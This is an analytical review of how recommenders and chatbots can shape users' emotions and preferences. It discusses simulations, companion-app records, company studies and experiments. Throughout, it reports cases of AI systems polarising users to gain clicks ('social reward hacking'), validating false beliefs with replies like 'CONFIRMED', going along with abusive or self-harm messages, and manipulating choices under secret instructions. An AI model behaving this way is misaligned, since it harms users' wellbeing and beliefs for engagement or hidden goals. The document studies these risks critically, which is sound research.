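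For most of the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users, now more partisan, clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated users the same way even if they had not appeared in its training. It did not tamper with the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

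Kasirzadeh and Evans did not instruct their recommender to polarise users, so the simulation shows that a system can learn to do this just by pursuing clicks. It is much weaker evidence of how often real systems do, because they built the polarising effect into their simulated users and describe the set-up as highly abstracted. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards, but the learning method still settled on tampering each time they retrained it.

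A chatbot that gets high ratings for comforting people would have more chances to get them if its users were upset more often. It could learn to upset them only if it had some way to do so and its training rewarded effects that appear many messages later.

### When a good reaction stops meaning a good outcome

People sometimes react well to things that aren't good for them, so pursuing good reactions can do harm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even when a company is sincerely trying to please its users. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

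In their model, each user has a thoughtful side, which knows when it has had enough, and an impulsive side, which sometimes carries on anyway. The chance that impulse leads the user to one more item is *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Once the thoughtful side has had enough, the user stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gets ten worthwhile messages from a chatbot session. Each is worth one unit more than whatever else the person could be doing, and every message after that wastes one unit of time. If *p* is 0, the session lasts ten messages and the net benefit is 10. If *p* is 0.8, it lasts 14 messages and the net benefit falls to 6. At about 0.91, it lasts 20 messages and the net benefit is zero. The company sees that sessions have doubled in length, but they would also get longer if the chatbot had simply become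 more useful, so the company can't tell from session length alone which has happened.

Ratings have a similar weakness. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that people feel relief and validation immediately and can easily express them in feedback. That feedback would not show a slow loss of patience with friends who disagree or take a day to reply. *Position* (2026) calls immediate satisfaction an "incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy" for what is valuable, because some discomfort is good for people in the long run.

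People can react well to an AI without benefiting from it, and without necessarily being harmed. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI encouraging people to bond with it improved their mood in the moment but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

### Social reward hacking

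AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a system that scores well in a way its designers did not want, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues extend the idea to relationships. They use "social reward hacking" to describe an AI system using social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions. This brings the system short-term gains, through longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. They suspect that this is most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least learn to recognise a deliberate manipulator, such as a romance scammer, and take precautions.

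AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, usually treats those wants as fixed. But a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a user wants, so a developer who keeps adjusting the chatbot to its users is responding to wants that the chatbot itself can keep changing. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose "socioaffective alignment", which would judge a system partly by its effects over time on a user's psychology and relationships.

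This would involve hard choices. A chatbot may have to disappoint someone now to help them later, and it is difficult to tell which choices are really a person's own once the chatbot has helped form their preferences. Developers would also have to weigh the comfort of an AI companion against the user's need for human company. Kirk and colleagues describe a possible slow loop in which lonely people often become more attached to AI, and that attachment could then crowd out the people in their lives. They acknowledge that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, so their case is mainly about what could happen.

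Deciding what counts as good for someone is also hard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health, leaving her content but eating badly. They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

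### Training on the next reply alone

The simulated recommender learned to polarise people because its training counted clicks over a whole session. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, say that existing reinforcement learning for language models takes only immediate preferences into account. If so, training does not reward a chatbot for making someone more dependent over ten messages. This is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt that drift will happen.

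Carroll and colleagues illustrate the point with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them if a recommender converted him. The recommender loses 100 points at first by converting him, then earns 100 points each time it shows him more. Its total returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third, so a system trained on one step at a time would never start converting him.

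A system trained over a short horizon can still learn tricks that work immediately, such as flattery. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so training on the next click encourages it, while training over a longer period can discourage it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some bad incentives but hides the delayed harm of other bad behaviour.

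Some chatbots are trained on outcomes beyond the next reply. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method for training conversational agents on outcomes that emerge over a conversation, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint. The companion-app company Chai has trained chatbots for engagement, and Williams and colleagues have tested what models learn from simulated users' feedback.

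Even if each model learns only from the next reply, choosing between models can bring back the longer-term incentive. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They trained programs on the current round alone, and almost all learned not to cooperate, as intended. The researchers then trained groups of programs side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate. Cooperating raised a program's later scores, so the copying step tended to preserve programs that happened to cooperate.

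A company does something similar to the website in Klenk's example when it tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best retention (the share of users who come back). A version that happens to ask a personal question whenever someone says goodnight could win such a test, even though its training never rewarded attachment.

The pressure from this kind of selection may be fairly weak. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the programs cooperated more when groups were larger and replacements more frequent, whereas a company might compare a handful of versions every few months. But its staff can also notice what raised retention and build more of it. Training on the current round alone did not always prevent cooperation either. With a different learning method and no copying, programs in three of five runs kept cooperating most of the time.

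### Users who get annoyed or leave

How a chatbot's messages affect people depends partly on how they interpret them. In the toy model, someone who finds the chatbot's sympathy hollow has a *b* near zero, so their feeling can't grow through mirroring, however much the chatbot does it.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much to trust it. This user became certain of a false belief much less often than the unsuspecting user. Her risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot when up to half of the replies were sycophantic, but it declined once the share reached about 60%, because she quickly noticed and stopped relying on the chatbot. Flattery was harder to detect when the chatbot gave only true evidence, selected to support her view. Irritation and suspicion may therefore eliminate blatant flattery but not the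 subtler kind.

Users can also quit, which gives a company a strong reason not to make its product too moreish. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement climbs steadily as the content becomes more moreish, then drops to zero when users go "cold turkey". But they quit only once the product does them no net good, which in the example above means after they have lost all ten units of benefit. The model also assumes that users can accurately judge what a product does for them. Someone who feels better after every conversation and slowly loses touch with friends may not connect the two.

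A system can look better than it is when dissatisfied users leave. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender whose readers became less likely to return when its top article did not interest them. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. If people who find a chatbot annoying stop using it, most of the feedback for the next version will come from people who liked it.

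## Do chatbots match their users' emotions? Evidence from conversation records

The toy model of a conversation assumed that a chatbot's reply carries some share, *k*, of the user's emotion. Researchers can estimate *k* from records of real conversations by comparing both sides' words. Working out from these records why a user's mood changed is much harder. Companies also own the largest collections, and outsiders cannot easily check the analyses that companies publish of their own products.

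### Screenshots from Reddit

*Illusions of Intimacy* measures mirroring in conversations that people chose to post on Reddit. The researchers collected images from January 2022 to December 2023 on forums about companion apps, which are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are the best known. An AI model transcribed the screenshots and labelled the speakers, producing more than 30,000 dialogues. Half had five turns or fewer. In a check of 200 screenshots, the model identified the right speaker about 89% of the time. Some of its mistakes could make two messages from the same speaker look like an exchange.

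A classifier trained on Reddit comments then scored every turn for eight emotions. Each score, from 0 to 1, reflects the classifier's confidence that the emotion is present. A high anger score therefore means that a message is clearly angry, but not necessarily very angry.

The researchers measured mirroring by estimating how much the chatbot's score for an emotion depended on the user's score in the preceding message. They used mixed-effects regression, which here fits a straight line to all the message pairs while allowing each dialogue its own starting level. The line's slope corresponds to *k*. For joy, the slope was 0.333, so if one user message scores 0.6 higher than another on joy, the reply to it will score about 0.2 higher on average.

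| Emotion | Slope | Chatbots' average score compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No clear difference |

All eight slopes are positive, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. (The paper's text gives 0.089 as the lowest slope, but its table lists 0.068 for surprise.) The chatbots followed users' joy about three times as closely as their anger. They also expressed more joy and optimism than users did, and less anger and disgust. The researchers think this is probably because of how developers train them.

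Sadness is an exception to this lean towards positive emotion, since the chatbots scored higher on it than users did. This may be because sympathy sounds sad. A reply such as "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt" would probably raise the sadness score, even though a friend who said it would be comforting the user rather than sharing their mood. A classifier that uses only the words will often miss that difference.

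### How strong the mirroring is

These slopes don't support the researchers' claim that chatbots "amplify" users' emotions. They base the claim on the chatbot's reply to the first message in which a user's score for an emotion passed 0.5. That reply scored well above the chatbots' usual level for the same emotion, but even weak mirroring would produce that result. At a slope of 0.113, a user whose anger score jumps by 0.8 gets a reply that scores only about 0.09 higher on anger.

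A chatbot could amplify an emotion by replying more intensely than the user wrote, or by making the user's next message more intense. The slopes are all far below one, so they give no sign that replies were more intense than messages, and the researchers did not test the effect on users' next messages. The true slopes may be somewhat steeper, because random errors in scoring users' messages pull an estimated slope towards zero. With the invented values in the toy model, a feeling grew only if *k* exceeded about 0.67, which is twice the slope for joy and six times the slope for anger. Mirroring this weak seems more likely to slow someone's recovery than to start a spiral, though that depends on how strongly the replies affect the user.

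Another headline figure is an average similarity of 0.46 between the emotions in a message and those in its reply. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the mix of emotions in two messages and ignores how high the scores are. It can range from −1 to 1, but here it cannot fall below zero because none of the emotion scores is negative. The researchers tested whether the average was above zero, which it was almost bound to be. If a message scores 0.8 for anger and 0.2 for joy, and the reply scores the reverse, their similarity is 0.47 even though they express mostly opposite feelings.

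A similarity score means more if we know how similar unrelated messages are. The researchers therefore compared real dialogues with randomly paired ones, using dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences by stretching or compressing either one and then adds up the remaining differences. Users were closer to the chatbots they were actually talking to than to chatbots from randomly paired dialogues.

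This is good evidence that users' and chatbots' emotions match, but it doesn't show that the chatbot adjusted to the user during the conversation. Pairing dialogues at random mixes up their subjects as well as their moods, so a user acting out a funeral might be paired with a chatbot telling jokes. Two people writing a sad story together would also match each other more closely than a random pair, even if neither noticed how the other felt. A researcher could separate the two explanations by shuffling the order of the replies within each dialogue, which keeps the subject but disrupts the timing. The screenshots are probably too short for this test, because each side usually has only two or three messages. They are also too short to show much emotional synchrony.

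### Who leads

The slopes describe only how the emotion in replies follows the emotion in users' messages. To estimate the effect of a reply's emotion on the user (*b* in the toy model), a researcher could predict the emotion in each user message from the emotion in the reply before it, while holding constant the emotion in the user's previous message.

*Illusions of Intimacy* uses a simpler test, counting who was first to score above 0.5 for an emotion. The researchers report that users were first in seven of the eight emotions and conclude that users typically set the tone while chatbots mainly react.

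Their detailed counts make this much less clear. At the first turn in the screenshot, the counts imply that anger spiked in 1,655 user messages and 1,275 chatbot messages. But chatbots were ahead at each of the next three turns, and over all four turns they had 4,270 first spikes of anger, compared with 3,898 for users. At the second and fourth turns, chatbots led in all eight emotions. The users' lead in the opening message may therefore depend largely on who speaks first in the screenshot. Many screenshots presumably start in the middle of a conversation, so an angry message at the top could be a reply to something the user cropped out.

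The same problem affects the findings on abuse. The researchers scored the dialogues for harmful content with an OpenAI moderation tool, and they state that users "overwhelmingly" start the harmful exchanges. Over the first four turns, that is true only of self-harm, where users had 164 first spikes and chatbots had 70. Sexual content was almost even, at 1,268 and 1,262. Chatbots had more first spikes than users for violence (1,909 to 1,476) and harassment (2,339 to 1,947).

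When users did send extreme messages, the chatbots "played along" with roughly 60–70% of the sexual and violent ones and about 45% of the harassing ones, and refused fewer than 10%. They did somewhat better with self-harm, politely refusing about 12% of the time, but in another 27% or so of cases they replied incoherently or not at all. When one user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, the chatbot answered "Goodbye".

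These percentages are rough, because another AI model sorted the replies and agreed with human judges on only 61% of a sample of 100. Some of the exchanges are plainly fiction. In one, a user says they have murdered the chatbot's entire family, and the chatbot calls them a monster. An angry reply continues that story naturally, but it would still count as mirroring.

People also tend to post conversations that are funny or shocking, and the researchers acknowledge that their collection overrepresents such exchanges. Extreme content appeared in 27% of the dialogues, and humour was the largest theme in other users' comments on it. The collection shows that the companion apps of 2022 and 2023 could follow a user's mood and go along with abuse, but it does not show how often they did so in ordinary use. Developers have since replaced the models behind those apps.

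### Emotional use of ChatGPT and Claude

Companies can study ordinary conversations because they store them. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, over two weeks in April 2025. Emotional and personal conversations made up 2.9% of them and were mostly requests for relationship advice or coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role play, so that share is presumably much higher on companion apps.

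This small share of conversations is consistent with the surveys in which about one in five American chatbot users said they got emotional support from chatbots, because the surveys counted people rather than conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot once about a divorce and a hundred times about spreadsheets would count as one of those users, even though only about 1% of their conversations were about the divorce.

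Emotional use is also concentrated in a small number of people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier used a language model to check for a particular sign of emotion, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers focused on people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Even in this group of about 6,000, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, signs of emotion appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

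ChatGPT used pet names and referred to a relationship more often with people who called it a friend. It may have been copying their affection, or its language may have encouraged that affection. In a randomised trial that Phang and colleagues ran at the same time, users did not respond to a more expressive voice with more emotion of their own, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

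OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened" emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for signs that someone was attached at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. At that rate, every 100 million weekly users would include about 150,000 people showing potential signs of such attachment.

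OpenAI warns that this estimate may change materially. If its detector wrongly flagged just one ordinary user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. The detector will also miss people who are attached but don't show it in what they type. More importantly for the question of drift, the figure doesn't track users over time. It includes people who were isolated before they used ChatGPT, and it can't be used to tell whether the chatbot's replies made anyone more attached.

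The same announcement does show that developers can change how a chatbot responds to attachment. OpenAI retrained its model to encourage contact with other people when a user seemed to rely on it emotionally. By the company's own standards, this cut the rate of poor replies in such conversations by about 80%. Clinicians who reviewed difficult examples found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the retrained model than from an older one, GPT-4o. However, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated.

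### Following the same people for months

If adapting to emotion tends to draw people in, their conversations should become more emotional over time. Phang and colleagues tested this by following heavy users for up to three months. For each person who used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a given classifier and fitted a straight line through the daily figures. Most lines were flat or fell, and a minority rose.

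This counts against the idea that emotional use normally leads to more of it, especially as these people were unusually heavy users. But the test slightly favours ChatGPT, because people entered the group on a day of exceptional use, when they may also have been exceptionally emotional, so some decline afterwards would be expected anyway.

The people whose lines rose matter more to the argument, because drift could harm a few users badly without changing the average. Some may have been responding to the chatbot, while others may have lost a job or a partner during those months. Phang and colleagues knew too little about the users' lives to tell. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people regularly about events in their lives and record what the chatbot wrote before each change in their use.

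### Do conversations spiral downwards?

Anthropic looked for spirals within single conversations. It took emotional conversations with at least six user messages, leaving out role play, and had a model rate the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows that the most common outcome was no change and that large swings in either direction were uncommon. The results formed a single cluster, whereas they would have formed two if a sizeable group of users had been spiralling downwards while others improved.

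Runaway misery therefore seems to be rare in conversations with Claude. Anthropic also suggests that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative patterns, but the comparison can't establish that. As Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, people tend to start these conversations when they are upset, and they describe the problem before they discuss what to do about it. In the toy model, an upset user calms down with a neutral chatbot, and more slowly with one that mirrors them a little. Both users end up more positive, so we can't tell from the improvement whether Claude helped people or slowed their recovery.

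The ratings also covered only the tone of the words. Anthropic told the model to ignore the subject, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive tone. A conversation in which someone became serene about dying would therefore count as an improvement. Ruth's hour of talking about her sister might also count as one if she enjoyed it, even though she had said she ought to go to bed.

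### Conversations that escalate

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looks at people's beliefs and decisions rather than their tone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. An AI model rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

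Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

Most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality got worse as they went on. Usually, the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on that. Some users began with a vague suspicion and ended up describing an organised campaign of surveillance, with Claude replying "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain" along the way. Claude seldom invented the false belief. This pattern closely resembles the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which a chatbot with no goal of its own supports whatever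 the user last said.

The other two risks did not usually build up this way. People who asked Claude to judge a partner's character, or to write their messages to a partner word for word, mostly kept asking for the same kind of help throughout the conversation. A self-reinforcing loop is therefore only one way a chatbot can gain influence over someone.

These escalating conversations are consistent with Anthropic's finding that users end up slightly more cheerful, because they are too rare to move an average and the earlier study deliberately excluded delusions. Some users who had adopted false beliefs also thanked Claude and told it "you've opened my eyes", which a rating of tone alone would probably score as an improvement. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had taken on or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users expressed no regret. The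 true rate is probably higher, because many people never return to tell a chatbot what happened.

A Claude model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The researchers used 132 summaries of groups of conversations to judge whether conversations were escalating, so their estimate of how many escalated is approximate.

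Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over that year, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the kinds of people who gave feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did the average conversation. Training on such ratings could push models in the wrong direction, although people who send feedback may not be typical users.

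The ratings and the rising trend don't show how much Claude contributed to any one person's spiral. Someone who already believes their neighbours are spying on them may look for confirmation until they find it, and might have become just as certain by reading internet forums. Measuring Claude's contribution would take an experiment.

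## Can a machine's emotional signals change how people feel? Short experiments

Unlike conversation records, experiments can settle whether the emotion in a chatbot's replies changes how the user feels, the effect labelled *b* in the toy model. This is because researchers randomly assign who gets an emotional signal from a machine.

### Signals to and from the body

Biofeedback is one of the oldest affective loops and one of the most open, since patients know what the device does and want it to work. A sensor measures something people don't normally control, such as heart rate, and they see or hear the reading so they can learn what lowers it. *Exposure Therapy With Personalized Real-Time Arousal Detection and Feedback* cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, linking one form of heart-rate biofeedback to lower anxiety and stress.

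The feedback loop may matter less than it seems. In the video game MindLight, a child wears a headset that measures brain activity, and a light in the game brightens as the child relaxes. Elke Schoneveld and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 136 anxious children to play either MindLight or an ordinary commercial game over five sessions. Anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the children may have improved because they expected help or because time passed.

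Expectation could also have affected the results for the Philips music players. Drivers who asked van der Zwaag's player to calm them knew what the music was supposed to do, and they may have grown calmer partly because they knew.

Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, avoided this problem by misleading their participants. They told 52 people to prepare a speech for an audience of strangers, and strapped a device to each person's wrist, which they said measured blood pressure. The device vibrated like a heartbeat for 25 of them, about 20% slower than their resting pulse, and was off for the other 27.

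Anxiety rose in both groups, but less in the group with the vibration. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, that group's average rose from 30 to 38, while the other group's rose from 33 to 47. Skin conductance also rose less in the vibration group. Heart rate did not differ between the groups, so the vibration group's hearts apparently did not synchronise with the device.

This is fairly good evidence that a machine can calm people who don't know it is meant to. It is weaker evidence that the slow rhythm was responsible, because the comparison group felt no vibration, and a fast or irregular buzz might have distracted people just as well. The difference in anxiety was also only just statistically significant, and at least one of the researchers was affiliated with the device's maker.

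In an earlier experiment, Jean Costa and colleagues told people that the vibration was their own heartbeat, which Azevedo and colleagues never did. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* lists 67 participants and a presentation task for that experiment. People who felt a slow pulse and believed it was theirs stayed less anxious than the comparison groups, one of which felt their real heartbeat. Such a trick is hard for people to notice. Salah and El Ali describe a study in which participants systematically underestimated their own heart rates.

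False heartbeats can also change what people like. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students photographs of seminude women while playing sounds they believed were their own heartbeats. The students preferred the pictures to which their hearts had seemed to react. Most nervous speakers would welcome a wristband that calms them, and the commercial version of Azevedo's device lets users choose the rhythm themselves. But a shop that used a false heartbeat to make customers feel excited about a product would be manipulating them by almost any definition.

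### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook ran a far larger experiment on 689,003 users without telling them. For one week it changed their news feeds, where its software already selected which friends' posts they saw. Some people saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and very slightly more negative ones. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these differences was about 0.02 standard deviations, compared with about 0.77 for anxiety in Azevedo and colleagues' experiment. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even an effect this small would matter across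 Facebook's whole user base, where it could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

Counting words does not measure mood very well. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may not mention a promotion but still be just as pleased about it. The feed also didn't respond to the user's emotions, so the experiment tested emotional contagion through software, not a full affective loop.

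The dispute afterwards was mostly about consent. The paper said that users had agreed to such research by accepting Facebook's data policy. Critics replied that accepting general terms of service is not informed consent to an attempt to change one's mood, and that nobody had a chance to opt out. The journal later published an expression of concern that made much the same point, but noted that a private company did not have to follow the rules that bind publicly funded researchers. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused.

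The experiment was unusual mainly because Facebook published it. Users in companies' routine A/B tests don't know which version they have either.

### Passing on a biased reading

People also rely on machines to judge what someone else is feeling, for example by asking a chatbot whether a partner's message sounds angry. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a small error in these judgements can grow as it passes from people to an AI and back.

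Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers. A new group of 50 first judged faces without seeing the program's answers, then judged more with its answer shown each time. In a parallel version of the experiment, people took the program's place.

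| Stage | "More sad" answers, chain with AI | "More sad" answers, chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Program or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, judging alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, seeing the others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The program exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were inconsistent. When the faces weren't enough to predict people's answers, favouring the more common answer improved its predictions. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then classified every set as sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same slight majority, its bias stayed at 3%.

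The new group's bias grew from 51% "more sad" answers in the first block with the AI to 61% in the last. People gave these answers before they saw the program's answer for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not simply copying it. The bias did not increase significantly with human partners.

People also deferred more to the AI, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with it, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person. To find out why, the researchers swapped the labels. The bias still rose to about 55% both when people thought the program was human and when they thought human answers came from an AI. The program's more biased answers and its reputation both seem to have contributed.

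The experiment measured only how participants judged other people's faces, so it doesn't show whether they became sadder themselves. Glickman and Sharot also never retrained the program on the new group's answers, so they showed each half of the loop but not the whole loop repeating. The same process can also help people. In a separate task, estimating the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than a biased one's, although both changed their judgements equally.

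### Chatbots and voices that adapt

The pilot in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is close to the toy model. The researchers asked 30 friends and relatives to imagine a computer problem and a mood, such as the end of a rough day at work, and then to ask a chatbot for help. For 14 people, software scored the emotion in each message and set the tone of the chatbot's reply, while the other 16 used a chatbot that stayed stoic.

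Negative feelings fell from about 2.5 to 1.9 on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between the two groups. But people trusted the adaptive chatbot more, rating it 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for the stoic one, and were more willing to use it again, although it solved no more problems.

A study of 30 people acting out invented problems could easily miss a moderate effect on mood. If the result holds up, though, it matters for drift into manipulation, because training on ratings or return visits would favour a chatbot that adapts to emotion even if the adaptation didn't make users feel better.

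It is hard to vary a machine's emotional tone without changing anything else. In *Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 49 people talked to a warm voice assistant, a flat one and an irritated one, and reported their mood after each. But the warm assistant also answered at once in a clear voice, while the irritated one took nine seconds and had a noisy, broken signal. Few people would enjoy such a slow, noisy assistant even if it spoke kindly, so comparing moods across the three could not isolate the effect of tone.

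Adapting to the user can also backfire. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either copied their writing style from message to message or kept its own. People were less satisfied with the copying chatbot and even rated it as less adaptive. Brandt and Wang think its shifting style made it seem incoherent. They tested style, not emotion, but a companion whose mood changed with every message might seem just as unstable.

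*A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared an ordinary robot with versions that gave small signals of attention matched to the sentiment of what people said. In the main tests, how much people disclosed about their thoughts, feelings or lives did not differ significantly between versions. A second analysis looked for a steady increase across the three versions and found small trends for facts and feelings that barely reached significance.

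In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people who had used an emotion-sensing version of Alexa tended to agree that it had influenced their feelings. But people are not very good at judging what has influenced them, as Glickman and Sharot's participants showed. *Sympatheia* (2026) collected 840 ratings of how well voice assistants' replies suited a user's stated emotion. These ratings don't measure whether the replies changed how the user felt, since a reply can suit someone's sadness without making them less sad.

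### Feeling heard

The most consistent benefit in short experiments is that people feel understood. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a complex situation they were dealing with and gave each of them a reply written by an AI or by another person. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did. The researchers also varied what they told people about who wrote the reply, and the same kind of reply made people feel less heard when they believed an AI had written it.

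These two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people in Yin and colleagues' experiment felt equally heard by AI and human replies when the labels were accurate. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people similarly rated advice as less empathetic and less reliable if they thought it came from an AI. This is evidence against Krook's suggestion that labelling a system as AI deepens trust in it, at least for medical advice.

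Labelling a reply as AI does not remove the effect, however. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between openly labelled human and AI replies to distressing situations. Participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time in the first three of four studies, yet rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. The rating gap was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. It shrank to about 0.2 in the third, which used human replies selected for quality, some written by trained crisis responders. Evidently, part of the AI's advantage came from being compared with people who weren't especially good at expressing empathy.

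People who pick an AI's reply may also be the people most likely to enjoy it. To account for this, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random and told them which they had. After five minutes of typing, people who had wanted the AI and got it reported more empathy and enjoyment than those who talked to a human. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than participants rated that of the human partners. Another AI scored the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them.

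Some of the comfort may come from talking about feelings, rather than from the partner. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also cites an experiment in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a human or a machine. Putting the fear into words at midnight might have helped someone like Ruth even if the chatbot had replied blandly.

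### From feelings to choices

An emotional signal matters more for manipulation if it changes what people do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with a chatbot. Some chatbots were meant to help. Others had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and some of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

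In the emotional dilemmas, people moved towards a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and in 13% with the helpful one. For purchases, the rates were about 60% with the manipulative chatbots and either 28% or 36% with the helpful one, as the paper gives different figures in different places. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates.

When the chatbot did use tactics, they tended to be pleasant. In the emotional dilemmas, it tried to make the person feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in only 5%. Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful, and fewer than one in ten of those facing emotional dilemmas mentioned a possible ulterior motive, though nobody asked them directly. Feeling good about a conversation is therefore weak evidence that it was harmless.

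Sabour and colleagues gave the chatbots their harmful goals, so the experiment shows that people are vulnerable to such a system but didn't test whether one would arise by drift. It also didn't isolate the effect of emotion, because the chatbots could also divert attention from the good option or make up facts.

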